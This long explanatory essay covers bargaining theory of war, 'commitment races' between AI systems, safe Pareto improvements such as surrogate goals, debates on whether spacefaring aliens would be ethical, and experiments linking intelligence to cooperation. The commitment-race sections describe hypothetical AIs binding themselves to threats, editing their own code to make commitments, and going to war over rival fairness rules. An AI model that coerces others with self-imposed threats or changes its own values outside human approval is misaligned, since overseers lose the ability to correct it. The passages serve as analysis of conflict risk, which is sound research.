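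Suppose two states, North and South, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. North has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself, whoever won. North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and South can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives North between 50 and 70 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If the territory can be divided and neither side enjoys taking risks, such a range always exists, so the question is why the two sides fail to agree on a division within it.

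Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose South may be stronger than it looks. If South is weak, the numbers are as before and it will accept 30. If it is strong, North would win only 30% of the time, and South will fight unless it gets at least 60. North can make one final offer:

- If North offers 60, South accepts whether it is weak or strong, and North keeps 40.
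- If North offers 30, a weak South accepts and North keeps 70. A strong South fights, and North can expect only 30 − 10 = 20.

If North thinks there is a 60% chance that South is weak, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 on average. That is more than 40, so North makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of war. It has made no mistake, given what it knows. A strong South would like to warn North, but a weak South would give the same warning to get a better deal.

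A more intelligent North might be better at estimating South's strength, but a more intelligent South might be better at bluffing. Proving its strength could also require South to reveal a weapon or plan that works only while it is secret. How accurately each side can judge the other depends on how good it is at finding things out compared with how good the other is at hiding them, and that balance doesn't necessarily improve when both become more intelligent.

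*War Is in the Error Term* accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but argues they are not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the paper's example, the one fact North can't see determines whether war follows, and North makes the same offer whatever that fact is.

Fearon's other explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal, even when both have full information. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both years' yield, and each side would again lose 10 by fighting. North would have an 80% chance of winning this year, but South is building an army that will cut that chance to 20% next year.

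If North attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. South can expect 30 from that war, so both would prefer a peace in which North gets between 150 and 170 over the two years. But South can hand over at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect 70 from fighting for the remaining yield, so it won't give up more than 30 then. North can therefore count on at most 130 from peace, which is less than the 150 it expects from war, so it attacks.

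South would promise North more, but next year it would have good reason to break the promise, and no authority could enforce it. This is the logic of preventive war, which some people urged on the United States in the 1940s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. More foresight makes the problem worse here, because if North didn't notice that South's army was growing, it would have no reason to attack.

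Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as which prince sits on a throne. He finds this a weaker explanation for war, because one side can usually compensate the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, because the two sides could toss a weighted coin for the throne instead of fighting if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

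### Commitment races

If a lack of binding promises causes wars, agents that could bind themselves would help prevent them. AI systems might be able to do this, for instance by showing others the instructions they will follow. Two such systems could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if each adopted the rule "I'll cooperate if and only if you are committed to this same rule".

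But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, the winner gains 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other can choose only between losing 1 and losing 100, so he swerves. She wins by giving up her ability to choose, but if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

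The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo generalised this in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of each option, regardless of how the options arose. He argues that such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because once someone else has made a credible threat, giving in has better consequences than resisting. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

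In this kind of race, knowledge can be a handicap. A driver who learns that the other driver can no longer steer has to swerve, but one who committed without looking does not. *The Commitment Races problem* stresses that committing first means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier in time. Agents that can predict each other might therefore start racing before they meet, and each would be under pressure to commit before thinking things through.

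They don't even have to be greedy. Suppose two AIs will one day divide 100 units of a resource. The first can use all of it, but the second can use only 50. Each has resolved to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Here it gives each AI 50 units.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here the fraction is two-thirds, so the first AI gets about 67 units and the second about 33.

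If the first AI has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands will total 117 units. Kokotajlo uses the same pair of rules to describe two AIs that meet years after making their commitments and are locked into all-out war. Both rules are respectable definitions of fairness, so AIs with excellent moral and mathematical understanding could still end up in such a war.

### Would a clever agent avoid the race?

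*The Commitment Races problem* answers the objection that threats and damaging fights should be rare among machines because they are fairly rare among humans. It argues that a machine could make a devastating commitment by editing its own code, and could prove that commitment more easily than a person can. Some AI bullies would also be harder to retaliate against than human ones. A human usually has to worry about getting a reputation for giving in or for bullying, but a machine that doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents may have less reason to care. And humans do make brutal threats, especially where there is no government to stop them.

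Another objection is that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would be intelligent enough to stay out of such races. An AI that rushed into a terrible commitment for fear of being too late would presumably fall for many other bad arguments, and would be too foolish to threaten anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The agent has a real incentive to commit early, so it may do so before it is wise enough to see the danger. By the time it understands its mistake, it may have made the commitment impossible to undo.

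He agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle the problem well, and expects them to do better than humans. But he worries about the AIs that developers will actually build. Some might follow a textbook account of rationality that takes the other side's commitments as given, and others might learn bad habits from people. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the possibility of such AIs and gives no estimate of how likely they are.

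According to Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more optimistic and thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would refuse to reward anyone for committing first, which would remove the reason to race. Suppose you and another agent have to divide $10, and you both get nothing unless you agree. You think $5 each is fair, but the other agent demands $6. If you always accept, it gains by being greedy. If you accept only 80% of the time, it can expect $4.80, which is less than the $5 it would get by making a fair offer. This gives it a reason to be fair, while still letting you reach a deal most of the time when you disagree about what is fair.

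This works well if the other agent adjusts its demand to your policy. But it may sincerely believe that $6 is its fair share, or may already have committed to demanding that much, perhaps in the hope that you would adjust. Then one deal in five fails, and both of you get nothing. Intelligence alone doesn't settle which of two stubborn agents should give way, so Yudkowsky's optimism depends on clever agents having similar enough ideas of fairness, or at least leaving themselves a way to disagree without losing much.

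### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between powerful AIs, is working on ways to make disagreement less harmful. In its example of a commitment race, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other did. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

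Its research agenda therefore focuses on safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever strategies they started with.

One form is a simulated war. North and South could bargain as before, but agree that if the talks fail, they will run an accurate simulation of the war and accept its result. If North has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 60 instead of 50, and South can expect 40 instead of 30. Neither has to change its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness. Single combat between champions is a rough historical parallel.

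Another form is a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care slightly more about something harmless, such as the safety of a worthless statue, than about what the agent really values. A blackmailer now does at least as well by threatening the statue, and the successor is just as likely to give in as before. If the successor refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, only the statue is damaged.

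An agent might refuse such a change even if it would benefit everyone. South may fear that North will demand more once it no longer has to worry about a real war, just as a well-insured driver may take less care. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents will therefore want to know that taking part won't lead the other side to raise its demands. Each side can ensure this by making the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part.

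The Center cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, every agent will choose a safe Pareto improvement for its own benefit. None will then end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others. The proof assumes that:

- agents choose their commitments independently of one another;
- they can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances;
- they don't expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who accept.

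The first assumption rules out the race to influence the other side by moving early. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds without that assumption, but that this needs more careful checking.

The Center thinks advanced agents would probably do all this unprompted, though not with overwhelming probability. An early AI, or the people supervising it, might make a crude commitment that later rules out a safe Pareto improvement. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AIs killed all the humans, no one could approve a surrogate goal. The Center is also unsure whether general progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

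A safe Pareto improvement reduces the damage from a failed negotiation, but the versions described here are designed to leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. That makes them attractive to selfish agents, who can avoid the damage of a war without giving anything up. But they offer very little to a party with no bargaining power. If North were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it could take the whole territory through a simulated war, and South would be spared only the fighting.

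## Must a spacefaring species be ethical?

If a species able to settle a galaxy reached Earth, humans would probably have nothing to bargain with and no way to punish mistreatment, so their safety would depend on what the visitors wanted. Several writers have argued that the visitors would be decent, or at least restrained, because a species without restraint could never have made the journey.

We have no spacefaring species to observe, so every argument on either side is an inference from theory and from one example, humans, who haven't yet sent anyone to another planet. The astronomer Caleb Scharf (2019) admits in *Galactic Extremism* that we know nothing about how other species would behave. With so little evidence, wishful thinking is easy. The anthropologist Ben Finney observes in *Exponential Expansion* that people who write about colonising the galaxy seem to choose their "hard realities",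 such as the energy the trip requires, to fit the future they already want for humanity.

### Surviving one's own weapons

The best-known argument comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), he reasoned that any radio message humans receive will probably come from a civilisation far more advanced than ours, since one even slightly less advanced than ours would have no radio telescopes. Even before anyone decoded it, the message would therefore show that a species can survive its "technological adolescence", when it has become able to destroy itself. Sagan returns to the idea in a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), quoted in Stafforini's *Fermi paradox*, where he writes that some civilisations limit what their members may do with their new powers and come through safely, while others perish.

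The science fiction writer David Brin, in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, attributes to Sagan the stronger claim that species which don't cure themselves of aggression will wipe themselves out. If that is right, any species that reaches Earth will have cured itself of aggression.

A species might also survive by luck. Suppose a million species become able to destroy themselves, and each has a 1% chance of doing so every year. About 49,000 of them will last 300 years without reducing that risk. But only about 43 will last 1,000 years, and after 10,000 years there will almost certainly be none. So Sagan's argument works well for very old species, because one that has been able to destroy itself for a million years has almost certainly found some way to reduce the risk.

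Kindness is only one way for a species to avoid destroying itself. Rival states may hold back for fear of retaliation, or one of them may win and disarm the rest. A government could also watch everybody closely enough to stop anyone from building a bomb. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, worries that AI could soon help a regime enforce its outlook permanently, through automatic censorship and lie detection. A species under such a regime might be very good at surviving.

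A species could also spread out. Scharf mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that humans should settle other worlds as a backup in case they ruin this one. Once a species lives around many stars, a war that destroys one planet no longer ends it, so its survival after that isn't evidence that it is peaceful.

Survival shows that the species had enough restraint and coordination not to perish while it was confined to one planet. The danger it overcame was to itself, so we can infer nothing about its concern for others. We can also infer little about how well it would deal with an equal. If a single government has run its planet for 100,000 years, nobody alive there has ever had to negotiate with a foreign power.

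### The cooperation behind a starship

Another argument is that nobody could build a starship alone, and the knowledge needed would take many generations to collect. In a reply to Brin, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow similarly argues that a solitary species would be very unlikely to develop interstellar radio, however clever its individuals were, because they wouldn't pass on and build up what they learned. So any species we can talk to must be social and cooperative.

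Brin thinks a spacefaring species may also need an open society. In most human societies that had farming and metal tools, a few families came to rule everyone else and suppressed new ideas to protect their position. He suggests that many alien species may be stuck this way, under rulers who would never allow spaceflight. On this view, the species that do reach space are more likely to be ones that spread power widely.

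The social scientist Peter Turchin, in *Aliens*, accepts that human cooperation has grown enormously, but he disputes what this implies about spacefaring species. He grew up in the Soviet Union reading science fiction in which any species advanced enough to travel between the stars had also reached communism, so contact was always friendly. He agrees that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He attributes this mainly to the growth of cooperating groups, which suppressed violence among their own members. Wars between societies got bigger but killed a smaller share of the population.

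Those wars were also worst between peoples who differed most. According to Turchin, most humans are reluctant to kill other humans, so they first have to persuade themselves that the enemy isn't human. This is easier when the enemy's culture is very different from their own. Aliens wouldn't have to persuade themselves, because we really aren't members of their species.

War may even have helped to produce the cooperation. In a 2020 study, Turchin, Thomas Currie and others examined where the largest societies appeared in Africa, Europe and Asia over 3,000 years. They found that these societies appeared more often where people had farmed for longer and where warfare was more intense. However, they used distance from the Eurasian steppe as a stand-in for warfare, and places near the steppe may have differed in other ways. If the finding is right, people learned to cooperate on a large scale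 partly to fight outsiders, so we can't take their cooperation as a sign of goodwill towards outsiders.

Barkow imagines an alien species that became intelligent while competing with another intelligent species, each killing off the other's slower members. Its survivors might be devoted to one another and automatically hostile to any other intelligent life. They would regard peace with aliens as insane, and might search the sky for enemies. He also imagines a species that has long let only conformists breed. Its members would need no police, because misbehaving would be unthinkable to them. They could probably organise a very long engineering project, but "behaving properly" would mean whatever their culture required.

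A species might not even need cooperation for the last step. If it builds machines that can design and launch starships, the machines can expand without the species. In a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred points out that this could undo much of the effect of a species' history on the values that spread through space. Evolution, culture and the danger of self-destruction may all have shaped the builders, but if the builders fail to give their machines the values they intended, the machines may pursue almost any goal.

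Even if the machines never rebel, a single ruler could use them in place of the scientists, workers and soldiers whose consent rulers have always needed. Brin's pyramids stagnate because their rulers hold back the people who might invent things, but a ruler with these machines could hold everyone back and still get inventions from the machines.

### Reasoning that widens concern

Both arguments so far are compatible with a species that is decent only to its own members. Robert Wright considers a more ambitious argument in *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*. He was responding to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival went for Native Americans. Wright draws on Singer's claim that people who reason with one another come to count outsiders' interests too. If the habits of reasoning that let a species build starships also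 widen its moral concern, by the time it could reach us it might care about every being that can suffer.

Wright hopes this is true but doubts that groups have learned to respect one another mainly through reason. He thinks they have mostly done so when they had something to gain. American prejudice against the Japanese declined after the Second World War largely because the Japanese had gone from enemies to trading partners and allies. Wright recognizes that if people are kind because they benefit from it, then in a century or two they might strip an inhabited planet in the most efficient way, however brutal, and move on to the next one.

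Wright suggests that self-interest will soon require real moral progress. Small groups can now do enormous harm, so preventing chaos may depend on people learning to see things from others' point of view, including their enemies'. Wright thinks most intelligent species might face this problem, because the laws of physics may let any species learn how to wreck its planet well before it learns how to leave its solar system.

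But a good interrogator can see an enemy's point of view without caring about the enemy, and a species could pass Wright's test with that skill alone. It would also have developed that skill to deal with those who could hurt it. The economist Robin Hanson, who also replied to Brin, thinks humans have become better at telling when aggression will benefit them. They start fewer pointless fights, but they are also quicker to take advantage of people who can't fight back. His example is academics who are polite to their equals but write unfair reviews of rivals who can't retaliate. He concludes that aliens who treat their equals well may still treat humans badly.

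Reasoning can also change who receives moral concern without extending it to more beings. *Wright the Failed Moralist* (First Things, 2010) objects that Singer himself treats a class of human beings as unworthy of the protection given to persons. Whether or not that is fair to Singer, a species that replaced "our own kind" with a more principled test for moral concern, such as a certain depth of thought, might sincerely conclude that humans failed it.

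Some philosophers and historians think alien ethics couldn't be very different from ours. Richards (2019), in *HPS Colloquium*, argues that our moral judgements are objective even though our moral capacity evolved, and that we can't coherently imagine an alien moral system that differs fundamentally from our own. This would rule out a species with a morality of pure conquest, but a species with a morality like ours could still conquer others, as humans did in the Americas.

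Turchin adds that even sincere moral concern could be dangerous. Visitors who hold all life sacred and are appalled at how we manage the planet might decide to immediately cut the human population to a sustainable 500 million. They would be acting on their ethics, like the utilitarian superintelligence that has no use for human brains.

### Fear of someone stronger

A selfish species might still behave well if it suspected that somebody stronger was watching. Bostrom has developed a version of this idea in two draft papers about how humans, and any superintelligence they build, should act. He calls whoever has the most power at the largest scale the "cosmic host". It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or beings running our world as a simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. For example, the universe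 may be infinite and so contain infinitely many civilisations, although he doubts that the part we can observe contains any others.

A host too far away to reach us could still affect us indirectly. We might care about what happens in regions it controls, and it might decide what to do there partly by predicting how civilisations like ours behave. Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) compares this to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. The worker never meets the senior manager but would still be wise to consider what she wants. Bostrom also suggests that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee from your house is to cooperate with "the great unknown". You would be following a rule of helping those much weaker than you, which you may hope that whoever is much stronger than you follows too.

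Unlike the other arguments, this one gives a completely selfish species a reason to spare the helpless. It can work even if the species thinks a host is unlikely. Suppose the species would gain 1 unit by clearing an inhabited planet and lose 1,000 if it were punished. It should leave the planet alone if the chance of punishment is above one in a thousand.

However, the host might want something else. If it is just as likely to punish a species for leaving the planet unused, the two risks cancel out and the species takes the planet. So the argument needs a reason to think a host would favour kindness. Bostrom guesses that we should be modest and cooperative, and avoid harming things the host probably cares about. But he also guesses that we should secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms, which might lead a well-behaved species to colonise as much as it can.

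The host may not agree on any norms, either. Bostrom allows that its members could be in conflict, or that its rules might give more weight to the powerful, as in a system of "one joule of free energy one vote". He also asks whether the weak would suffer under norms shaped by the powerful. They might not, because some of the powerful may be kind. One faction may also protect the weak to win their support against another, though only if their support is useful to it.

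Greater intelligence could also weaken the argument. A superintelligence should be better than we are at working out what the host wants, and Bostrom expects it to comply when that is in its own interest. But he notes that some self-interested reasons for complying depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. A species that had searched its galaxy and found only weaker neighbours would have less to fear, though it still couldn't rule out that it was living in a simulation. Without self-interested reasons, it would comply only if it already had moral motives.

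### The fastest settlers

Even if most spacefaring species were kind, the ones that reached us might not be typical. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that some values lead to faster expansion than others, so we should expect those values to be more common among whoever controls the most territory. A civilisation that worries about polluting space will probably settle less of it than one that values settlement for its own sake.

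This selection can happen within a civilisation as well as between civilisations. The post quotes an argument Hanson made in 1998 about an expanding wave of colonies. If nobody owns the worlds ahead, the settlers at the front will be those who care most about staying there. Groups that stop to write a constitution, or to check whether a planet has inhabitants, fall behind. After enough generations, the settlers at the front may be people whom those on the original planet would find appalling.

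How much this matters depends on how much values affect speed. If two civilisations spread outwards in all directions and one is 10% faster, it will cover 33% more space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. But nothing travels faster than light. If the kinder civilisation reaches 98% of light speed and the ruthless one 99%, the ruthless one covers only about 3% more space. A commenter on the post argues that with good enough engines, even slightly expansionist civilisations would spread almost as fast as extreme ones.

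Kind species may also choose to expand quickly. The post cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that beings who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives would expand nearly as fast as "locusts" who wanted only to expand, because they could claim the territory first and pursue their ideals later. A civilisation could also fix its values permanently before it set out, which would prevent them from changing at the front of its expansion. The post calls the selection effect trivially true but its strength very uncertain.

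Other writers doubt that advanced species would expand at all. According to Brin's *Xenology*, Sagan and the astronomer William Newman suggested that truly advanced cultures would stop their populations from growing. Centauri Dreams (2008) reports that the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions whether expansion is the natural course even for humans. A lack of expansion may explain why we haven't met anyone, but it doesn't make a meeting safer, because any visitors will come from the species or factions that do expand.

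Scharf thinks such factions could be the worst of their kind. He points out that Genghis Khan, the Romans and the British built empires for reasons other than running out of room. If natural selection works everywhere, every species will contain some individuals who are more ruthless or more devoted to an idea than the rest, and crossing interstellar space may take individuals like that. Scharf acknowledges that this is speculation. A persecuted minority looking for somewhere quiet to live might be just as determined.

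### The dark forest

A civilisation could have decent values and still attack us out of caution. This is the "dark forest" argument, which takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It compares the galaxy to a forest at night, full of armed hunters who can't tell whether a sound comes from a friend or an enemy. Each hunter does best to stay silent and shoot first. The argument assumes that:

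- every civilisation puts its own survival first;
- civilisations keep growing, but resources are limited;
- no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions or make a promise the other can trust;
- a weak civilisation may become a dangerous one before its neighbours can react;
- a strike can destroy its target completely without revealing who launched it.

The middle assumptions are fairly plausible. In 1979 Sagan estimated that the nearest civilisation might be about 300 light years away. A question and its answer would then take 600 years, and either side could change beyond recognition in that time. The reasoning behind preventive war applies here too, because a rival could grow much stronger during the delay.

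The last assumption matters most. Suppose you discover a young civilisation and think there is a 5% chance that it will destroy you one day. A strike would have a 99% chance of destroying it, but if the strike failed, the survivors would destroy you. Striking therefore reduces your risk from 5% to 1%. Now add a 10% chance that somebody else sees the strike and decides that you are too dangerous to leave alive. Your risk from striking rises to about 11%, so waiting is safer. A strike would be riskier still if the target had hidden colonies. This calculation also gives no weight to the lives of the target's people, and a civilisation that cared about them even a little would need a greater threat to justify killing them all.

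Bostrom's argument and the dark forest hypothesis both begin with a civilisation that doesn't know who else is out there. It should be gentle if unseen powers punish aggression, but hide if they destroy whatever they notice. Even a more intelligent civilisation can't find out which kind of galaxy it lives in without evidence.

The evidence we have is weak. Hanson finds it worrying that nobody seems to be broadcasting, because if aliens are close enough to answer us within centuries, the galaxy should contain thousands of other civilisations that could make themselves noticed. But an empty galaxy would be just as quiet, and so would one full of Brin's stagnant pyramids. Living things have kept oxygen in Earth's air for over two billion years, and a good enough telescope could detect it from another star, yet nobody has sterilised the planet. This counts against hunters who destroy any living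 world they find, but not very strongly, because if they had come, there would be no humans to discuss it. It doesn't count against hunters who wait for signs of technology.

Brin, Hanson and Barkow disagree about much of this, but all three oppose sending deliberate messages to aliens for now. Hanson also worries about accidental ones. Large antennas across most of the galaxy could detect signals from the radar at the Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico, which has since collapsed. He calculated that the world spent about two billionths of its income on sending those signals, and used this as a rough estimate of their value. By that estimate, the signals weren't worth sending if they added even a one-in-a-billion chance that aliens would eventually destroy us. The estimate is crude, and it leaves out the chance that friendly aliens would help us. But anyone who dismisses his worry on the grounds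 that advanced species must be ethical would need to be almost certain of that.

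## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Economists have watched thousands of people play the prisoner's dilemma for money. These experiments help show whether players who are likely to meet again settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which theory leaves open. If intelligence helps people reach the better of these two equilibria, groups with high intelligence test scores should end up cooperating more than groups with low scores.

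### Sorting players by test score

Proto and colleagues tested this at the University of Warwick, with 792 participants across all versions of their experiment. On the first day, participants took a Raven test, in which they chose the missing piece of each patterned grid. They came back two days later to play. In the main comparison, higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, and nobody told them how the sessions had been assigned. The researchers later asked roughly 100 participants what they thought the basis was, and only one or two mentioned intelligence.

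The players spent 45 minutes on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs given earlier (48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected). Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. When a game ended, everyone started a new one with a new anonymous partner.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates over the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the high-scoring groups, while it stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups.

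The researchers also estimated which strategies people used in the last five games, and what each strategy would earn on average against the rest of the group. "Conditional cooperation" here covers tit-for-tat, the grim strategy and similar plans that begin by cooperating and then respond to the other player's moves. The table includes a second version of the experiment, in which the chance of another round was only 0.5.

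| | High scorers, 0.75 | Low scorers, 0.75 | High scorers, 0.5 | Low scorers, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share always defecting** | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| **Share cooperating conditionally** | 87% | 53% | 40% | 23% |
| **Points per round from always defecting** | 32.7 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| **Points per round from conditional cooperation** | 46.9 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.2 |

At 0.75, 44% of the low scorers' play was constant defection, although conditional cooperation would have earned them about 7 points more per round. Their choice may have been more reasonable than that gap suggests. Unlike the researchers, the players couldn't see the whole group's choices, so someone whose last few partners had all defected had some reason to expect the next one to do the same. Even a low scorer who found the best strategy would have earned 10 points less per round than a high scorer who found it,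 because so many others in the low scorer's group were defecting.

High scorers chose faster, so they played more games in the 45 minutes and had more chances to learn. This explains only part of the difference, because after equal numbers of rounds, constant defection still made up 21% of play among high scorers and 43% among low scorers.

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, had already found a similar pattern across universities by comparing repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But a university's average is a poor guide to the scores of the particular students who took part. Students at selective universities may also be richer, or more used to trusting one another. The Warwick experiment avoided the first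 problem by testing every player, and reduced the second by drawing both groups from the same university.

### Slips in carrying out a plan

Most of the gap at Warwick came from small failures to stick to a strategy. Proto and colleagues counted a defection as an error if it followed a round in which both players had cooperated, because none of the strategies they identified gives either player a reason to defect then. These errors made up only about 2.5% of choices, but people with lower scores made more of them.

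Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose two cooperators play a four-round game, and each has a 1% chance of slipping after every round of mutual cooperation. They will finish without a slip about 94% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will do so only about 74% of the time. A slip usually provokes defection in return, and a player who has just had a bad experience is less likely to cooperate at the start of the next game.

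These errors do gain the defector 2 points straight away. The researchers suggest a connection with what psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In an experiment they describe, people watched pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out the item on the right if it was a letter. A minus sign meant they should switch to the left. People with lower scores tended to ignore the sign, although they had understood the instruction. A player who intends to keep cooperating might similarly neglect that plan when a quick gain is available.

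If this is right, the gap should disappear in games that offer no quick gain, such as the stag hunt. Each player gets 48 points if both hunt the stag, 25 for hunting a hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. A player who abandons a successful stag hunt therefore loses points immediately. Groups with high and low intelligence scores both soon learned to hunt the stag together and kept doing so. But the high-scoring groups again did better in a game where the players could each get 48 by compromising, or one could get 52 by breaking the compromise. Intelligence mattered when players had to weigh an immediate gain against a larger loss later.

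The researchers found no sign that high scorers had kinder motives. After the games, they asked people whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and high and low scorers gave similar answers. People may not know or admit their real motives, but the two groups also behaved similarly at the start of the sessions, which suggests that the high scorers didn't arrive with a stronger wish to cooperate.

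In other sessions, the researchers sorted people by personality instead. Groups of more agreeable people, who tend to be more trusting and altruistic, were about 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game. This advantage faded as the less agreeable groups also learned to cooperate. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk being cheated. Intelligence had more influence than agreeableness on how much people cooperated in the end.

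### Who the other players are

Experimenters can't assign intelligence to people, but they can choose whom people play with. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports an experiment with 214 participants in Heidelberg, in which some sessions again separated high and low scorers and others mixed them.

The separated sessions confirmed the Warwick pattern in a second country, although the low scorers did better than those at Warwick. Constant defection settled at a little over a fifth of their play, compared with 44% at Warwick. A low score therefore doesn't fix a group's level of cooperation.

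Mixing low and high scorers helped the low scorers. Over the first 20 games, sessions made up only of low scorers cooperated about 22% less often than mixed sessions, and their players earned 5.6 fewer points per round. The gap persisted in later games. Sessions made up only of high scorers cooperated about 10% more often than mixed ones at first, but this difference later disappeared. Mixed sessions did better overall than separated ones because the low scorers gained more than the high scorers lost.

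In mixed groups, the high scorers became harsher and were less likely to return to cooperation after a partner had defected against them. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes lose track of their own strategy or choose the wrong action. When errors are rare, forgiveness is valuable because it lets two players recover from a slip. As errors become more common, harsher strategies do better. In the extreme case, where each step of a player's strategy is as likely to go wrong as right, neither player's choice affects what the other does next, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

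An intelligent player's willingness to cooperate can therefore depend on how competent the other player seems. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when players have information about their partner's intelligence in advance. They had 100 participants play the same dilemma at a continuation probability of 0.75. In some sessions, players saw their own Raven test score and a narrow range that contained their partner's. In the others, they saw neither.

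Showing the scores reduced cooperation. After about ten games, players who could see them were roughly 15 percentage points less likely to begin a new game by cooperating. The change was clearest among players who knew they had the higher score, and it was stronger when the difference in scores was large. The evidence on their lower-scoring partners was mixed, since in some respects they seemed to become more trusting. The lower scorers lost about 2.3 points in the opening round of each game because of the disclosure, while the higher scorers made no significant gain.

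The higher scorers may have expected a lower-scoring partner to make more mistakes, and on average they would have been right. But players who couldn't see the scores cooperated more, so showing the scores left the group worse off.

Lambrecht and colleagues also studied the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. If they agree on one option, the first player gets 48 points and the second gets 25. If they agree on the other, the payoffs are reversed, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. The fair solution is to take turns. But when players could see that they had the higher intelligence score, they insisted on their favourite option more often. More attempts to coordinate then failed, so the higher scorers didn't get their preferred outcome more often, although their partners got theirs less often.

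When Lambrecht and colleagues cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12 points, disclosure no longer had a significant harmful effect. They suspect that people were less willing to give in for only 12, which discouraged the higher scorers from trying to pressure them. If so, the higher scorers' behaviour depended on how much resistance they expected.

### Games with only one solution

In all these games, players had to settle on one of several equilibria. Other games have only one, and intelligence seems to help people reach it. For example, when players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name zero.

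When the same people play repeatedly, the numbers they name can approach zero gradually. If 22 wins the first round and everyone names 22 in the next, the best number falls to about 15. If everyone then names 15, it falls to about 10. Proto and colleagues report that Gill and Prowse (2016) studied a repeated game of this type and found that more intelligent players reasoned better and reached the equilibrium faster.

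An experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) included a game called Hit 15. Two players take turns adding one, two or three to a running total, and the one who reaches 15 wins. A player who reaches 11 can always win, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then reach 15. By the same reasoning, the player should aim for 7 before 11, and for 3 before 7. People with higher test scores came closer to playing this way.

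Playing an equilibrium doesn't always take high general intelligence, though. In one game, a hider and a seeker each choose left or right. The seeker gets three pieces of apple for finding the hider on the left but only one on the right. The hider gets two pieces for avoiding the seeker on either side. In equilibrium, which few people would find by instinct, the hider goes left only a quarter of the time, because the seeker can then expect three-quarters of a piece from either side.

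Christopher Martin and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzees play competitive games of this general kind on touch screens at Kyoto University. The chimpanzees' choices came very close to the equilibrium frequencies, closer than those of two groups of humans in comparable experiments, and shifted as expected when the researchers changed the payoffs. Since the chimpanzees can't have derived the solution with algebra, they may simply have been good at noticing and exploiting an opponent's habits, which pushes both players towards equilibrium over many rounds.

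So an animal can compete very well without being able to explain what it is doing.

### When cooperation stops paying

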